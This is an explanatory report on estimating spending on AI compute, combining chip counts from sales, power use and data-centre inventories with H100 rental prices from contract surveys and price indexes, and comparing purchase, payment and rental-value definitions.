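# Measuring AI compute spending with GPU rental rates and chip-sales data

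## What counts as spending on AI compute

Spending on AI compute is the cost of the computing power that companies, governments and researchers use to train and run AI models. Most of that power comes from specialised processors in data centres. Nobody publishes a world total, because most of these processors are used by their owners or under private contracts, so analysts have to estimate it. One method is to multiply the number of chips by the hours they are available and the going hourly rental rate. Analysts can then check the chip count against chip makers' sales figures. But "compute spending" has at least three common meanings, and an estimate of one can be far from the correct figure for another.

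### Chips, owners and users

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for the large-scale parallel arithmetic that AI models need. The leading examples are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives a release price of $34,000 for Nvidia's 2022 flagship, the H100. It puts shipments by the five largest designers at roughly 20 million chips by the end of 2025.

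Companies often use AI chips they don't own. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, most of the world's AI computing power belongs to the hyperscalers, a few technology companies with enormous data centres (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and sometimes Oracle). OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the computing power they use. Except for Meta, which has no cloud division, the hyperscalers rent chips to customers like these. Hyperscalers also use chips in their own AI laboratories and in products such as search and ad ranking. Epoch AI cannot tell which of these uses is the largest.

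When Google trains a model on its own TPUs, it pays no rent, so there is no price to observe. When companies do rent chips, the terms are mostly private. Even a large disclosure, such as the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 ahead of a share sale, reveals little about them. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) lists minimum commitments of $44.9 billion to Microsoft through May 2033, about $114.5 billion to Google through July 2033 and $110.0 billion to Amazon through April 2036. An outsider can't calculate an hourly rate from these sums without knowing how many chips and hours they cover. All three suppliers also own shares in Anthropic, so even a visible rate might not be available to an unrelated customer.

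That leaves advertised offers. In 2022 CoreWeave, a neocloud (a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips), offered reserved H100s from $2.23 an hour, according to the title of its announcement in the *'AI hardware' directory* on gwern.net. Estimates of compute spending have to apply prices like this to a great many chips that nobody rents on those terms.

### Purchases, payments and rental value

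The figure most often in the news is companies' annual spending on chips and data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, and $720–740 billion planned for the full year. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion of that, a figure Chittum (2026) also reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

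Some of this money has little to do with AI chips. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion, mostly on technical infrastructure. About 65% of the infrastructure money bought servers and networking equipment, which comes to about $33 billion at most, including ordinary servers. Alphabet also expects servers to last six years and data centres seven to 40, so it will get most of the use from its 2026 purchases in later years.

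Official investment statistics also measure purchases, but GDP is a poor measure of them because it subtracts imports. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) puts US investment in computing equipment at roughly $400 billion a year and finds that net imports of the same equipment offset almost all of it.

A second meaning is the cash that users pay to cloud companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic's compute expense was $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, though an accounting expense can differ from the cash paid in the quarter. A world total of such payments would omit the computing that hyperscalers do for themselves on their own chips. It would also count some chip-hours twice, because Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers. Payments can also differ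 from use, because Anthropic owes minimum payments to Microsoft, Google and Amazon "regardless of actual usage".

Anthropic's headline commitments are even further from what it spends in a year. Forlini's upper total of $567 billion includes contracts that run for as long as 20 years. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amended filing about a week later gave a figure of $895.4 billion.

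The third meaning is the rental value of all chips in use, which is what a year of their services would cost at market rent, whether or not anyone pays it. A chip that Google keeps for its own use counts the same as an identical one that it rents out, and a chip rented out through two cloud companies counts once. Multiplying the number of chips by hours and rental rates gives this value.

The three can differ widely for a single chip. Suppose a company buys one for $30,000 and runs it for five years. The chip is available for 8,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, and the market rent for a chip of its age starts at $2.25 an hour and falls by 25 cents a year. These rents are invented, though the starting rent is close to CoreWeave's old offer. The table gives users' payments for two cases, one where the owner keeps the chip for its own work and one where a customer rents it for five years at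 a fixed $1.75 an hour.

| Year | Purchase | Payments, owner uses the chip | Payments, five-year contract | Market rent per hour | Rental value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $0 | $14,000 | $2.25 | $18,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $0 | $14,000 | $2.00 | $16,000 |
| 3 | $0 | $0 | $14,000 | $1.75 | $14,000 |
| 4 | $0 | $0 | $14,000 | $1.50 | $12,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $14,000 | $1.25 | $10,000 |
| Total | $30,000 | $0 | $70,000 | | $70,000 |

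In year one, spending on this chip is $30,000, $18,000, $14,000 or nothing, depending on the definition. By year five, the purchase is long past, the chip's rental value has fallen to $10,000, and the contract customer pays $4,000 more than that. Over the chip's whole life, the rent comes to more than twice the purchase price because it also has to cover the server around the chip, the network, the building, electricity, staff and a return on the owner's money. Adding the purchase to the rent would count the chip twice, since the owner recovers the purchase price through the rent.

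For a whole fleet, the gap between purchases and rental value depends on growth. Suppose new chips always cost $30,000 and rent for $2.25 an hour in their first year. A company that buys one chip every year will, in its fifth year, spend $30,000 on purchases and hold five chips with a rental value of $70,000. If it instead doubles its order each year, buying one chip, then two, four, eight and sixteen, it will spend $480,000 in the fifth year and hold chips with a rental value of $506,000. The two totals can therefore nearly match in a boom, but only because the growth rate happens to bring them close.

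### Imputed rent

Economists use the term "imputation" for putting a market value on something that nobody pays for. The best-known case is the rent that national accounts assign to people who live in homes they own. In the US, this rent was about $2.5 trillion in 2025, according to official data in FRED's *Personal consumption expenditures* series.

*Housing Services in the National Economic Accounts* (Mayerhauser and Reinsdorf, 2007) explains how the US accounts treat owner-occupied housing. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, treats an owner-occupier as both landlord and tenant, and values the housing at the rent of similar rented homes. Otherwise, GDP would fall whenever a tenant bought their home and stayed in it, even though the housing had not changed. The ONS, Britain's statistical office, makes the same point with two homeowners who could rent their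 homes to each other and would consume just as much housing as before. Similarly, if Google and Microsoft rented each other's chips, payments to cloud companies would rise sharply without any change in the amount of computing.

The procedure for housing is fairly easy to adapt to chips. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/1949* (2021), statisticians group dwellings by features such as size and location, find the average private rent in each group, and apply it to every dwelling in that group, owned or rented. They would group chips by model.

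Housing statisticians have also faced several of the problems that chips pose, including which rents to average and whether to count empty homes. The ONS found that a simple average of the rents it collects in a year gives too much weight to new contracts, when most tenants are on existing ones. Its 2026 revision, which dealt with this among other things, lowered measured rents by 1–3%. Advertised GPU prices also overrepresent new contracts. BEA's *Improved Measures of Housing Services for the U.S. Economic Accounts* (2021) added the rental value of homes standing vacant for sale or rent to the total. Anyone measuring compute spending likewise has to decide whether to count idle chips.

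Matching an asset to similar rentals can also miss differences in quality, as the BEA paper shows. After matching owned to rented homes by local area, structure, age and number of rooms, BEA adds an "owner premium" for these differences, which raises the imputed total by 35–40%. BEA can make this adjustment because so many homes are rented. The United States had about 43 million rented homes in 2017 and 77 million occupied by their owners, according to *owner premium adjustment in housing imputations* (2019). Nobody has a comparable survey for chips. A hyperscaler's chips sit in clusters of many thousands with fast links between them, so an advertised offer for a handful of GPUs may be a poor match. The direction of the mismatch is unclear, since a big cluster can be worth more per chip but a big customer can negotiate a lower price.

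Under European rules, if private tenants rent less than 10% of dwellings, a country may switch from rents to the user cost, the yearly cost of holding and running the asset, without having to justify the change. If other rentals are common, their rents must also be very different from private rents. It is hard to say whether AI chips would fall below the 10% threshold, because Epoch AI cannot rank the hyperscalers' uses of them.

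Ageing is a worse problem for the analogy. Until 2021, BEA estimated owners' rents by adjusting a 2001 benchmark each year for prices and quality, but a benchmark that old would be useless for chips. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Older chips keep working after that but rent at a different rate, so an estimate needs new prices for every chip model every year.

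Imputed rent on a home belongs in GDP as consumption because the household consumes the shelter the home provides. A company, however, uses its chips to make something else, and the price of what it sells already has to cover their cost, so adding imputed chip rent to GDP would count it twice. Imputed chip rent measures the market value of the computing the economy uses.

### The basic formula

Written out, the estimate is:

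spending = sum over chip types of (chips × hours × rental rate)

One million H100s, available for 8,000 hours in the year at $2.00 an hour, come to $16 billion. The arithmetic is trivial, but every term hides a choice:

- Chip types: how finely to divide the stock. Broad groups mix chips that rent for very different amounts, while narrow ones leave models for which no rent is on record.
- Chips: which ones count, and when. A fast-growing stock is much larger in December than in January, so a yearly total needs the average over the year. Delivered chips can also wait weeks or months for installation, which is one reason why turning sales into a working stock takes a separate step.
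- Hours: whether to count the hours in which a chip is available, on rent or actually computing. If a chip is available for 8,000 hours and busy for 5,000, the choice changes its value by more than a third. Available hours fit the BEA treatment of vacant homes.
- Rental rate: for what contract length, at what date, at list price or the price after bargaining, and with how much of the server, network and power included.

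Because the number of chips, the hours and the hourly rate are multiplied together, errors in the same direction compound. Overstating each by 10% overstates the total by 33%.

Analysts often simplify the calculation by converting every chip into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing the peak number of dense 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second (arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits, excluding any speedup from skipping zeros) by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion matters because computing power can grow at a different rate from the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the chip designer Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026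 than in the second, but that their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy because it is based on chips' on-paper specifications. It leaves out how much memory a chip has, how fast the chip can read and write it, and how fast chips can exchange data. These can matter as much as arithmetic speed for running large models. In November 2026 Epoch AI released an index for inference (running a trained model) that accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year before, and a renter who wanted it for agents would presumably pay more for it.

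A single price per H100-equivalent can therefore overstate or understate a chip's rental value. At $2.00 an hour and 8,000 hours, a million TPUv7s, counted as 2.3 H100-equivalents each, would have a rental value of $36.8 billion. If customers would pay only 1.8 times the H100 rent for a TPUv7, the right figure is $28.8 billion, and the single price overstates it by 28%. If they would pay three times the H100 rent because of the memory or the links, the right figure is $48 billion. H100-equivalents are good for adding up computing power, but the formula should use a chip model's own rent where one exists.

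## Counting chips and hours from power use and data-centre records

Chip makers' sales are the most obvious source for the number of AI chips in use, but an estimate of compute spending that starts from sales has to be checked against a chip count from another source. The main candidates are the electricity that chips use and the data centres that house them, though many published electricity figures also depend on chip shipments.

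### From gigawatts to chips

A cluster of AI chips needs far more power than the chips alone. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents a database of GPU clusters, calculates the peak as:

total power = chip power rating × number of chips × server overhead × facility overhead

The chip power rating is the thermal design power, the most heat that the cooling system has to remove from one chip. Server overhead covers the other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors, switches and storage. Facility overhead covers cooling and losses in power delivery. Engineers call it power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total power to the power of its computing equipment. Solving for the number of chips gives:

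number of chips = total power ÷ (chip power rating × server overhead × facility overhead)

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI uses a server overhead factor of 1.82, based on the specifications of Nvidia's H100 server. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) puts the facility overhead factor of AI data centres at 1.1 for 2025. Each H100 therefore needs 700 × 1.82 × 1.1 = 1,401 watts, so one gigawatt supports about 714,000 H100s, with half of the power reaching the GPUs themselves.

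For Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, it is easier to start from a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Hardware* describes the GB200 rack as 18 trays with four GPUs each, plus nine trays of switches. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 NVL72 AI server* cites a rating of 132 kilowatts from the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo. That is 1,833 watts for each of the 72 GPUs, including its share of the rest of the rack. With the same facility overhead, a gigawatt supports about 496,000 GPUs, 30% fewer than with H100s, though each Blackwell GPU is much faster.

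Both results are probably too high for a gigawatt of total capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its newer database of data centres adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers. It also uses a higher facility overhead, 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators, because cooling systems need the most power on hot days. An overhead of 1.1 is closer to a yearly average (Google's was 1.09 in 2025), so it is better suited to estimating electricity use over a year than peak capacity.

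| Overheads | H100s per gigawatt | GB200 GPUs per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Server overhead, facility overhead of 1.1 | 714,000 | 496,000 |
| Plus 14% for other equipment | 626,000 | 435,000 |
| Plus 14%, facility overhead of 1.2 | 574,000 | 399,000 |
| Plus 14%, facility overhead of 1.4 | 492,000 | 342,000 |

The choice of overheads can therefore lower the count by almost a third, before any doubt about the power figure itself.

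The chip model matters about as much. Treating a gigawatt of GB200s as H100s overstates the number of chips by 44%. It also prices each chip at an older model's rent, which lowers the spending estimate, but the two errors would cancel out only by chance.

Most large owners have a mix of chip models, and the mix changes. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of IT power (the power available to computing equipment) and 199,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. IT power would rise by two-thirds, but computing power would rise by a factor of 4.5, mostly because newer chips do more per watt. Computing power per watt also differs widely between owners. In Epoch AI's late-November 2026 figures, Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any known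 site, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has 946 megawatts but 36% more computing power than the New Carlisle site.

### Capacity, contracts and actual use

The formula uses the power that chips need when all of them run at full load. Electricity statistics measure data centres' actual consumption, which is lower. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60–80% of capacity at the sites it tracks, because of idle time and maintenance. Similarly, Pilz and colleagues found that peak power was about 1.5 times average power in supercomputers with both figures on record. If a data centre full of H100s has a gigawatt of capacity and draws 700 megawatts on average, putting the 700 megawatts into the formula gives 500,000 chips instead of 714,000.

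The right correction is uncertain. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, model a server's average draw as:

average power = (busy power × utilisation) + (idle power × (1 − utilisation))

They assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, and that utilisation is 80% for training but will reach only 20% for inference by 2030. If a busy server draws its full rating, a training server then averages 84% of its rated power and an inference server 36%. Some industry experts told them that idle servers might draw as much as 50%, which would raise the inference average to 60%. The same amount of electricity implies two-thirds more inference servers if each averages 36% of its rated power than if each averages 60%.

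Total electricity use alone doesn't show whether a fleet is small and busy or large and mostly idle. In one of Smith and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, the same servers use 21% more electricity than in the central case, because the inference servers are busier and draw more power when idle.

Estimates based on contracted power can include chips that haven't been installed yet. The International Energy Agency (IEA) notes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first and then fill up gradually. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres use only about 50% of their connection capacity on average. At that rate, a one-gigawatt connection would deliver 500 megawatts. If that is 60–80% of what the installed equipment could draw, the equipment needs 625–833 megawatts at full power, enough for 446,000–595,000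 H100s. This range is rough because the 50% figure covers data centres of all kinds, but it is well below the 714,000 H100s that a full gigawatt could power.

The last problem is that most data-centre electricity doesn't go to AI. The IEA puts global data-centre consumption at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives the IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres as 155 terawatt-hours, and warns that the line between these and other data centres isn't always clear. Using the total instead would more than triple the estimated number of chips.

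Annual use of 155 terawatt-hours is an average draw of 17.7 gigawatts over 8,760 hours. If data centres used 60–80% of their capacity, that capacity was about 22–29 gigawatts, enough for 16–21 million H100s at 1,401 watts each. This chip count is an average for the year. If the fleet grew steadily by 50% during the year, it would be 20% larger than the average at the end of December.

Other estimates of data-centre electricity use differ considerably from the IEA's. The Energy Institute, an industry body, publishes S&P Global's figure of about 788 terawatt-hours for the world in 2025. Our World in Data attributes 150–200 terawatt-hours of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out. For the United States, Smith and colleagues estimate 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 and growth of 22% in 2025, which gives a 2025 total of about 234. E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption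 jumps 17%* reports 256 from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, and McCarthy, writing for Canary Media, reports nearly 313 from the Energy Institute. The highest of these last three totals is a third above the lowest. None of the US figures is for AI alone.

### Power totals that come from chip sales

The count of 16–21 million H100s is not an independent check on sales. IEA's *Energy demand from AI* names projected server shipments as the key input to the agency's model. According to IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025), the agency gets its figures for installed equipment from IDC, a market research firm. Smith and colleagues also use IDC's shipment data. They explain that analysts in this market estimate revenue from AI chips and convert it into units using modelled selling prices, which is much like estimating chip numbers from company sales. If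 those shipment figures are wrong, the electricity estimate will be wrong in the same direction.

Epoch AI's best-known power figure is even more directly circular. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. It multiplies its estimate of the number of chips sold of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 for servers, cooling and everything else. Reversing the calculation just returns the sales estimate. If Epoch AI had overstated every chip maker's sales by 20%, the power total would also be 20% too high, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

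*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts AI's power use in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak. Epoch AI published that guide and had already made the same comparison for its sales-based total, so the guide shouldn't count as a second source.

Metered consumption would be better evidence. Ireland's statistics office publishes it for data centres, but estimating the number of chips from it would still require the AI share and the average load. S&P Global's approach is also less obviously tied to chip sales, since it starts from installed data-centre capacity. But Our World in Data notes that the result is sensitive to assumptions about how much of that capacity is in use, and the published total isn't for AI alone.

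### Inventories of data centres

Finding the data centres one by one is more promising. Pilz and colleagues did this for what they call AI supercomputers, systems that had at least 1% of the computing power of the leading one when they started operating. Using automated searches for company announcements and news, they found more than 20,000 web pages and about 2,500 possible systems. After adding existing lists and checking entries, they had a dataset of about 500 supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025.

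The dataset held only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage varied widely by chip and company. It included 20–37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China. It covered 43% of Meta's chips and 10% of those at Amazon's cloud division. Multiplying every chip count by about seven to estimate the world total would therefore give far too many H100s and far too few TPUs, making the estimated rental value wrong as well.

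Epoch AI's newer database relies less on what companies choose to announce. Researchers look for large sites in satellite images and record when buildings get roofs and cooling equipment. AI data centres give off so much heat that most need rows of fans on the roof or beside the building. From the number and size of the fans, Epoch AI estimates how much heat a site can remove, and from that the power of the computers inside. Researchers also check against permits, which operators usually need for diesel backup generators and which often list the number and size of the generators.

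Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at one building in Omaha and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts. Few sites allow such a clear check. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

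Errors can be much larger when researchers misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Some of Amazon's buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

The coverage of Epoch AI's data-centre database has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, described 13 US sites with about 15% of the computing power that chip makers had delivered. *AI data centers* gives a share of 44% across 86 sites by September 2026. On December 3, 2026, the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. The database still has few sites that opened before 2024, so it will miss many older chips. It also covers data centres below 100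 megawatts less well, and these could together have a lot of computing power.

Epoch AI estimates coverage by comparing the inventory with its own estimate of chip sales, so dividing the inventory by 46% to get a world total just reproduces that sales estimate. Pilz and colleagues' 10–20% coverage estimate also comes from comparisons with chip production and sales.

The inventory can provide a minimum for the amount of hardware installed. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's 96 sites had 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. With the 14% allowance for other equipment, that is enough to run 10.4 million H100s or 7.2 million GB200 GPUs. Neither number is a count, because the sites also contain Google's and Amazon's chips, but a sales estimate that implied much less hardware would be hard to believe. Some errors in individual sites should cancel out across the 96, but an error in the cooling model or the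 overheads would remain because it affects many sites in the same way.

Even this minimum depends partly on sales. Epoch AI often doesn't know which chips a site uses, so it infers them from its estimates of what the owner had bought by then, allowing a quarter between sale and deployment. Parts of those ownership estimates come from its work on data centres, although it says it leaves these parts out to avoid circularity. The safest comparison with sales uses the IT power itself, with the chip mix worked out separately from company statements or permits where these exist.

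The inventory's dates also matter, because an announced site should count only once chips are running there. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, counts 21 large AI data centres still under construction in the United States. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. Even when coverage is incomplete, a growth rate like this can be used to check the growth of a chip stock estimated from sales, provided that the tracker follows a consistent set of sites and isn't just finding more of them.

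### Which hours to count

After counting the chips, we still have to decide how many hours to charge for. The table shows what one million H100s would cost at $2.00 an hour for different numbers of hours. The 8,000 available hours and the 85% rental rate are invented, and the two busy rows use Smith and colleagues' utilisation figures.

| Hours counted | Hours per chip | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
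| Every hour in the year | 8,760 | $17.5 billion |
| Hours available for use | 8,000 | $16.0 billion |
| Hours rented, at 85% of those available | 6,800 | $13.6 billion |
| Busy hours, training at 80% | 6,400 | $12.8 billion |
| Busy hours, inference at 20% | 1,600 | $3.2 billion |

"Utilisation" causes a lot of confusion because it can mean different things. A cloud company may use it for the share of hours that customers pay for. Smith and colleagues use it for average computing intensity as a share of the maximum, so a server that works all year at half speed has a utilisation of 50%. The busy hours in the table are therefore equivalent hours at full speed. They are also the least reliable figures in the table, because Smith and colleagues found little measured data and relied on what industry experts told them.

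Available hours are the best choice for estimating the rental value of the chip stock. Someone who rents a chip for a year also pays for the hours when it sits idle, and an owner who leaves a chip idle gives up the rent it could have earned. Low utilisation in inference isn't necessarily waste, because companies install enough servers for peak demand, and many of those servers are lightly used for the rest of the day. Counting only busy hours at the normal rent would value a million inference chips at $3.2 billion, although renting them for the year would cost $16 billion.

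Rented hours are the right count for a different total, what users pay cloud companies. Busy hours help measure how much computing gets done, but they would need a price per unit of work. The calendar total of 8,760 hours is simple and, in this example, only 9.5% too high.

The hours counted also have to match the price. If a cloud company rents out a chip for $3.00 an hour but finds customers only two-thirds of the time, it earns an average of $2.00 per available hour. Multiplying $3.00 by all the available hours would overstate its income by 50%. A customer with a one-year contract at $2.00 an hour pays for idle hours too, so that price can be multiplied by all the available hours without adjustment.

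## Choosing a rental price

An H100 has no single rental price. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on AI systems for scientific research, lists on-demand rates from providers' websites in September 2026. They were about $2–3.50 an hour at specialist clouds and $7–11 at hyperscalers. Renting a million H100s for 8,000 hours a year would cost $16 billion at $2 an hour and $88 billion at $11. Most large customers don't pay these rates, because they rent on longer contracts with private prices. So we have to decide which contracts matter before looking for a price series that covers them.

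### The market by contract length

The fullest public description of the market comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys cloud companies and their customers and sometimes arranges rentals itself. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides rentals by how long the customer commits.

The shortest rentals are on-demand rentals, spot rentals, and contracts of less than three months. An on-demand customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time. A spot customer pays less but can lose the chip at short notice. Much of this capacity is what providers have left after filling their longer contracts, though a few companies, such as Runpod and Lambda, specialise in short rentals.

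Smaller AI laboratories and companies that build products on AI use contracts of three months to about three years. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year price the most sensitive sign of a shortage, because large buyers turn to one-year contracts when they run out of capacity elsewhere.

Deals of four or five years are mostly for leading AI developers. A typical deal covers 50 or 100 megawatts, which SemiAnalysis equates to about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. At a hypothetical price of $3.00 per GPU per hour, 24,000 GPUs would cost $3.2 billion over five years. Cloud companies like such deals because they can borrow against the promised income. A hyperscaler sometimes signs the contract with a neocloud and resells the capacity to the AI developer at a higher price, so the same chip can have a wholesale and a retail price.

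Longer contracts account for most of the value of GPU rentals. According to SemiAnalysis, customers rent most GPUs for at least six months, and four- and five-year deals make up a very large share of the neocloud market. On-demand prices are the easiest to find, but they apply to a small part of rental spending.

A one-year contract price is better for a yearly estimate than a five-year price. A fixed five-year price averages the high rents of a chip's early years with the lower rents of its later ones. In the earlier five-year example, the fixed $1.75 was 22% below the market rent in the first year and 40% above it in the last. A one-year price follows the market much more closely, and it still comes from customers who make firm commitments. It is also the only contract price for which SemiAnalysis publishes a long history.

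### How price series are built

The simplest method is to collect advertised prices from websites. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) does this for 17 GPU models and 75 providers. It takes the median of each provider's weekly prices in a month, then the median across providers. In early November 2026, the H100 median was $3.92 an hour on-demand and $3.26 for reserved capacity, which mixes commitments of different lengths. The index weights all providers equally, regardless of how many chips they have. It excludes negotiated contracts and providers that give prices only on request.

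Prices from online marketplaces, where many small owners offer GPUs, can be based on very few observations. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) groups offers on the marketplace Vast.ai by machine size and by whether the machine is in a data centre, which gives at most six prices per GPU model per day. The reference price is the median of these and requires at least three. The dataset has 9,928 valid prices for five models over 381 days, or about five per model per day. According to the paper, none of the sources it cites gives the true prices of unobserved offers.

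Index companies try to stop one provider or a bad reading from distorting the index. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index*, a July 2026 draft set of rules, describes an hourly index of on-demand prices from 15 providers, excluding hyperscalers. Every advertised price gets equal weight, but no provider can have more than 25% of the total weight. Suppose one provider has 60 listings at $2.00 and several others have 40 between them at $3.00. The plain average is $2.40. With the cap, it is 0.25 × $2.00 + 0.75 × $3.00 = $2.75.

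CF Benchmarks' rules also drop a provider if its average price has moved by more than 33% since its last accepted reading or is more than 60% away from the panel's median. These checks catch errors, but they can also hide real price changes. The index repeats its previous value if fewer than five providers pass, which could happen if most of them raised prices sharply at once.

By contrast, SemiAnalysis' composite index gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The H100 version also includes contract prices from the firm's surveys. The H100 index was $2.80 in March 2026.

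The surveys are the best public evidence on contract prices. Each month SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers what GPUs rent for, and checks the answers against actual transactions. It publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which was $2.10–2.70 for one-year H100 contracts in April 2026. SemiAnalysis arranges some deals itself, so it sees prices that outsiders don't, but it also has a commercial interest in this market.

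Other companies build indexes for investors to trade on. Silicon Data (2025) announced a daily H100 index that drew on 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and adjusted them for differences in configuration. Ornn's competing index uses prices from negotiated transactions, according to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market*. In late May 2026 the two H100 indexes were within about a cent of each other, at about $2.63. But *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide, reports that Silicon Data's index had risen gently before then, while Ornn's had jumped to about $3.20 and fallen back. Two indexes that agree on one day may therefore have different yearly averages.

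CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes planned futures on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about one GPU for a month, and investors could trade up to 36 months ahead. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* notes that both indexes track on-demand prices and that the exchange operator ICE plans futures on a different index. The US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), has held up CME's launch. Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval by early October. Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that exchanges were still preparing at the end of that month. Smaller bets already exist. FutureSearch's *January 2027* (2026) covers a Kalshi prediction-market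 contract that depends on the average of Ornn's index for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

Prices of GPU rental futures would show the rents traders expect, which would help in valuing chips over several years. But futures wouldn't make an on-demand index more representative of long contracts.

The table compares recent H100 rental prices. Two EconoTimes articles, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), report three of these prices without naming the index.

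| Series | Method | H100 price per hour | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | Survey, middle half of prices | $2.10–2.70 | April |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | Weighted mean, hyperscalers count more | $2.80 | March |
| Transaction index in EconoTimes | Completed neocloud rentals, larger ones count more | $2.74 | October 16 |
| Advertised rates in EconoTimes | Median of 36 on-demand listings | $3.53 | October 12–18 |
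| Sarı, reserved | Median across providers, mixed terms | $3.26 | Early November |
| Sarı, on-demand | Median across providers | $3.92 | Early November |
| Implied price in EconoTimes | Index not named | $2.95 | November 28 |

The autumn price readings range from $2.74 to $3.92, so the highest is 43% above the lowest. This difference comes more from the method than from the date, since the lowest and highest on-demand medians are both well above the readings from other kinds of index taken before and after them. An estimate of spending should give larger rentals more weight, so the transaction index suits it better than the medians. But none of the autumn figures is a one-year contract price.

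### H100 prices since 2023

SemiAnalysis gives the following history for the H100. The ranges again cover the middle half of prices.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | | | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
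| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

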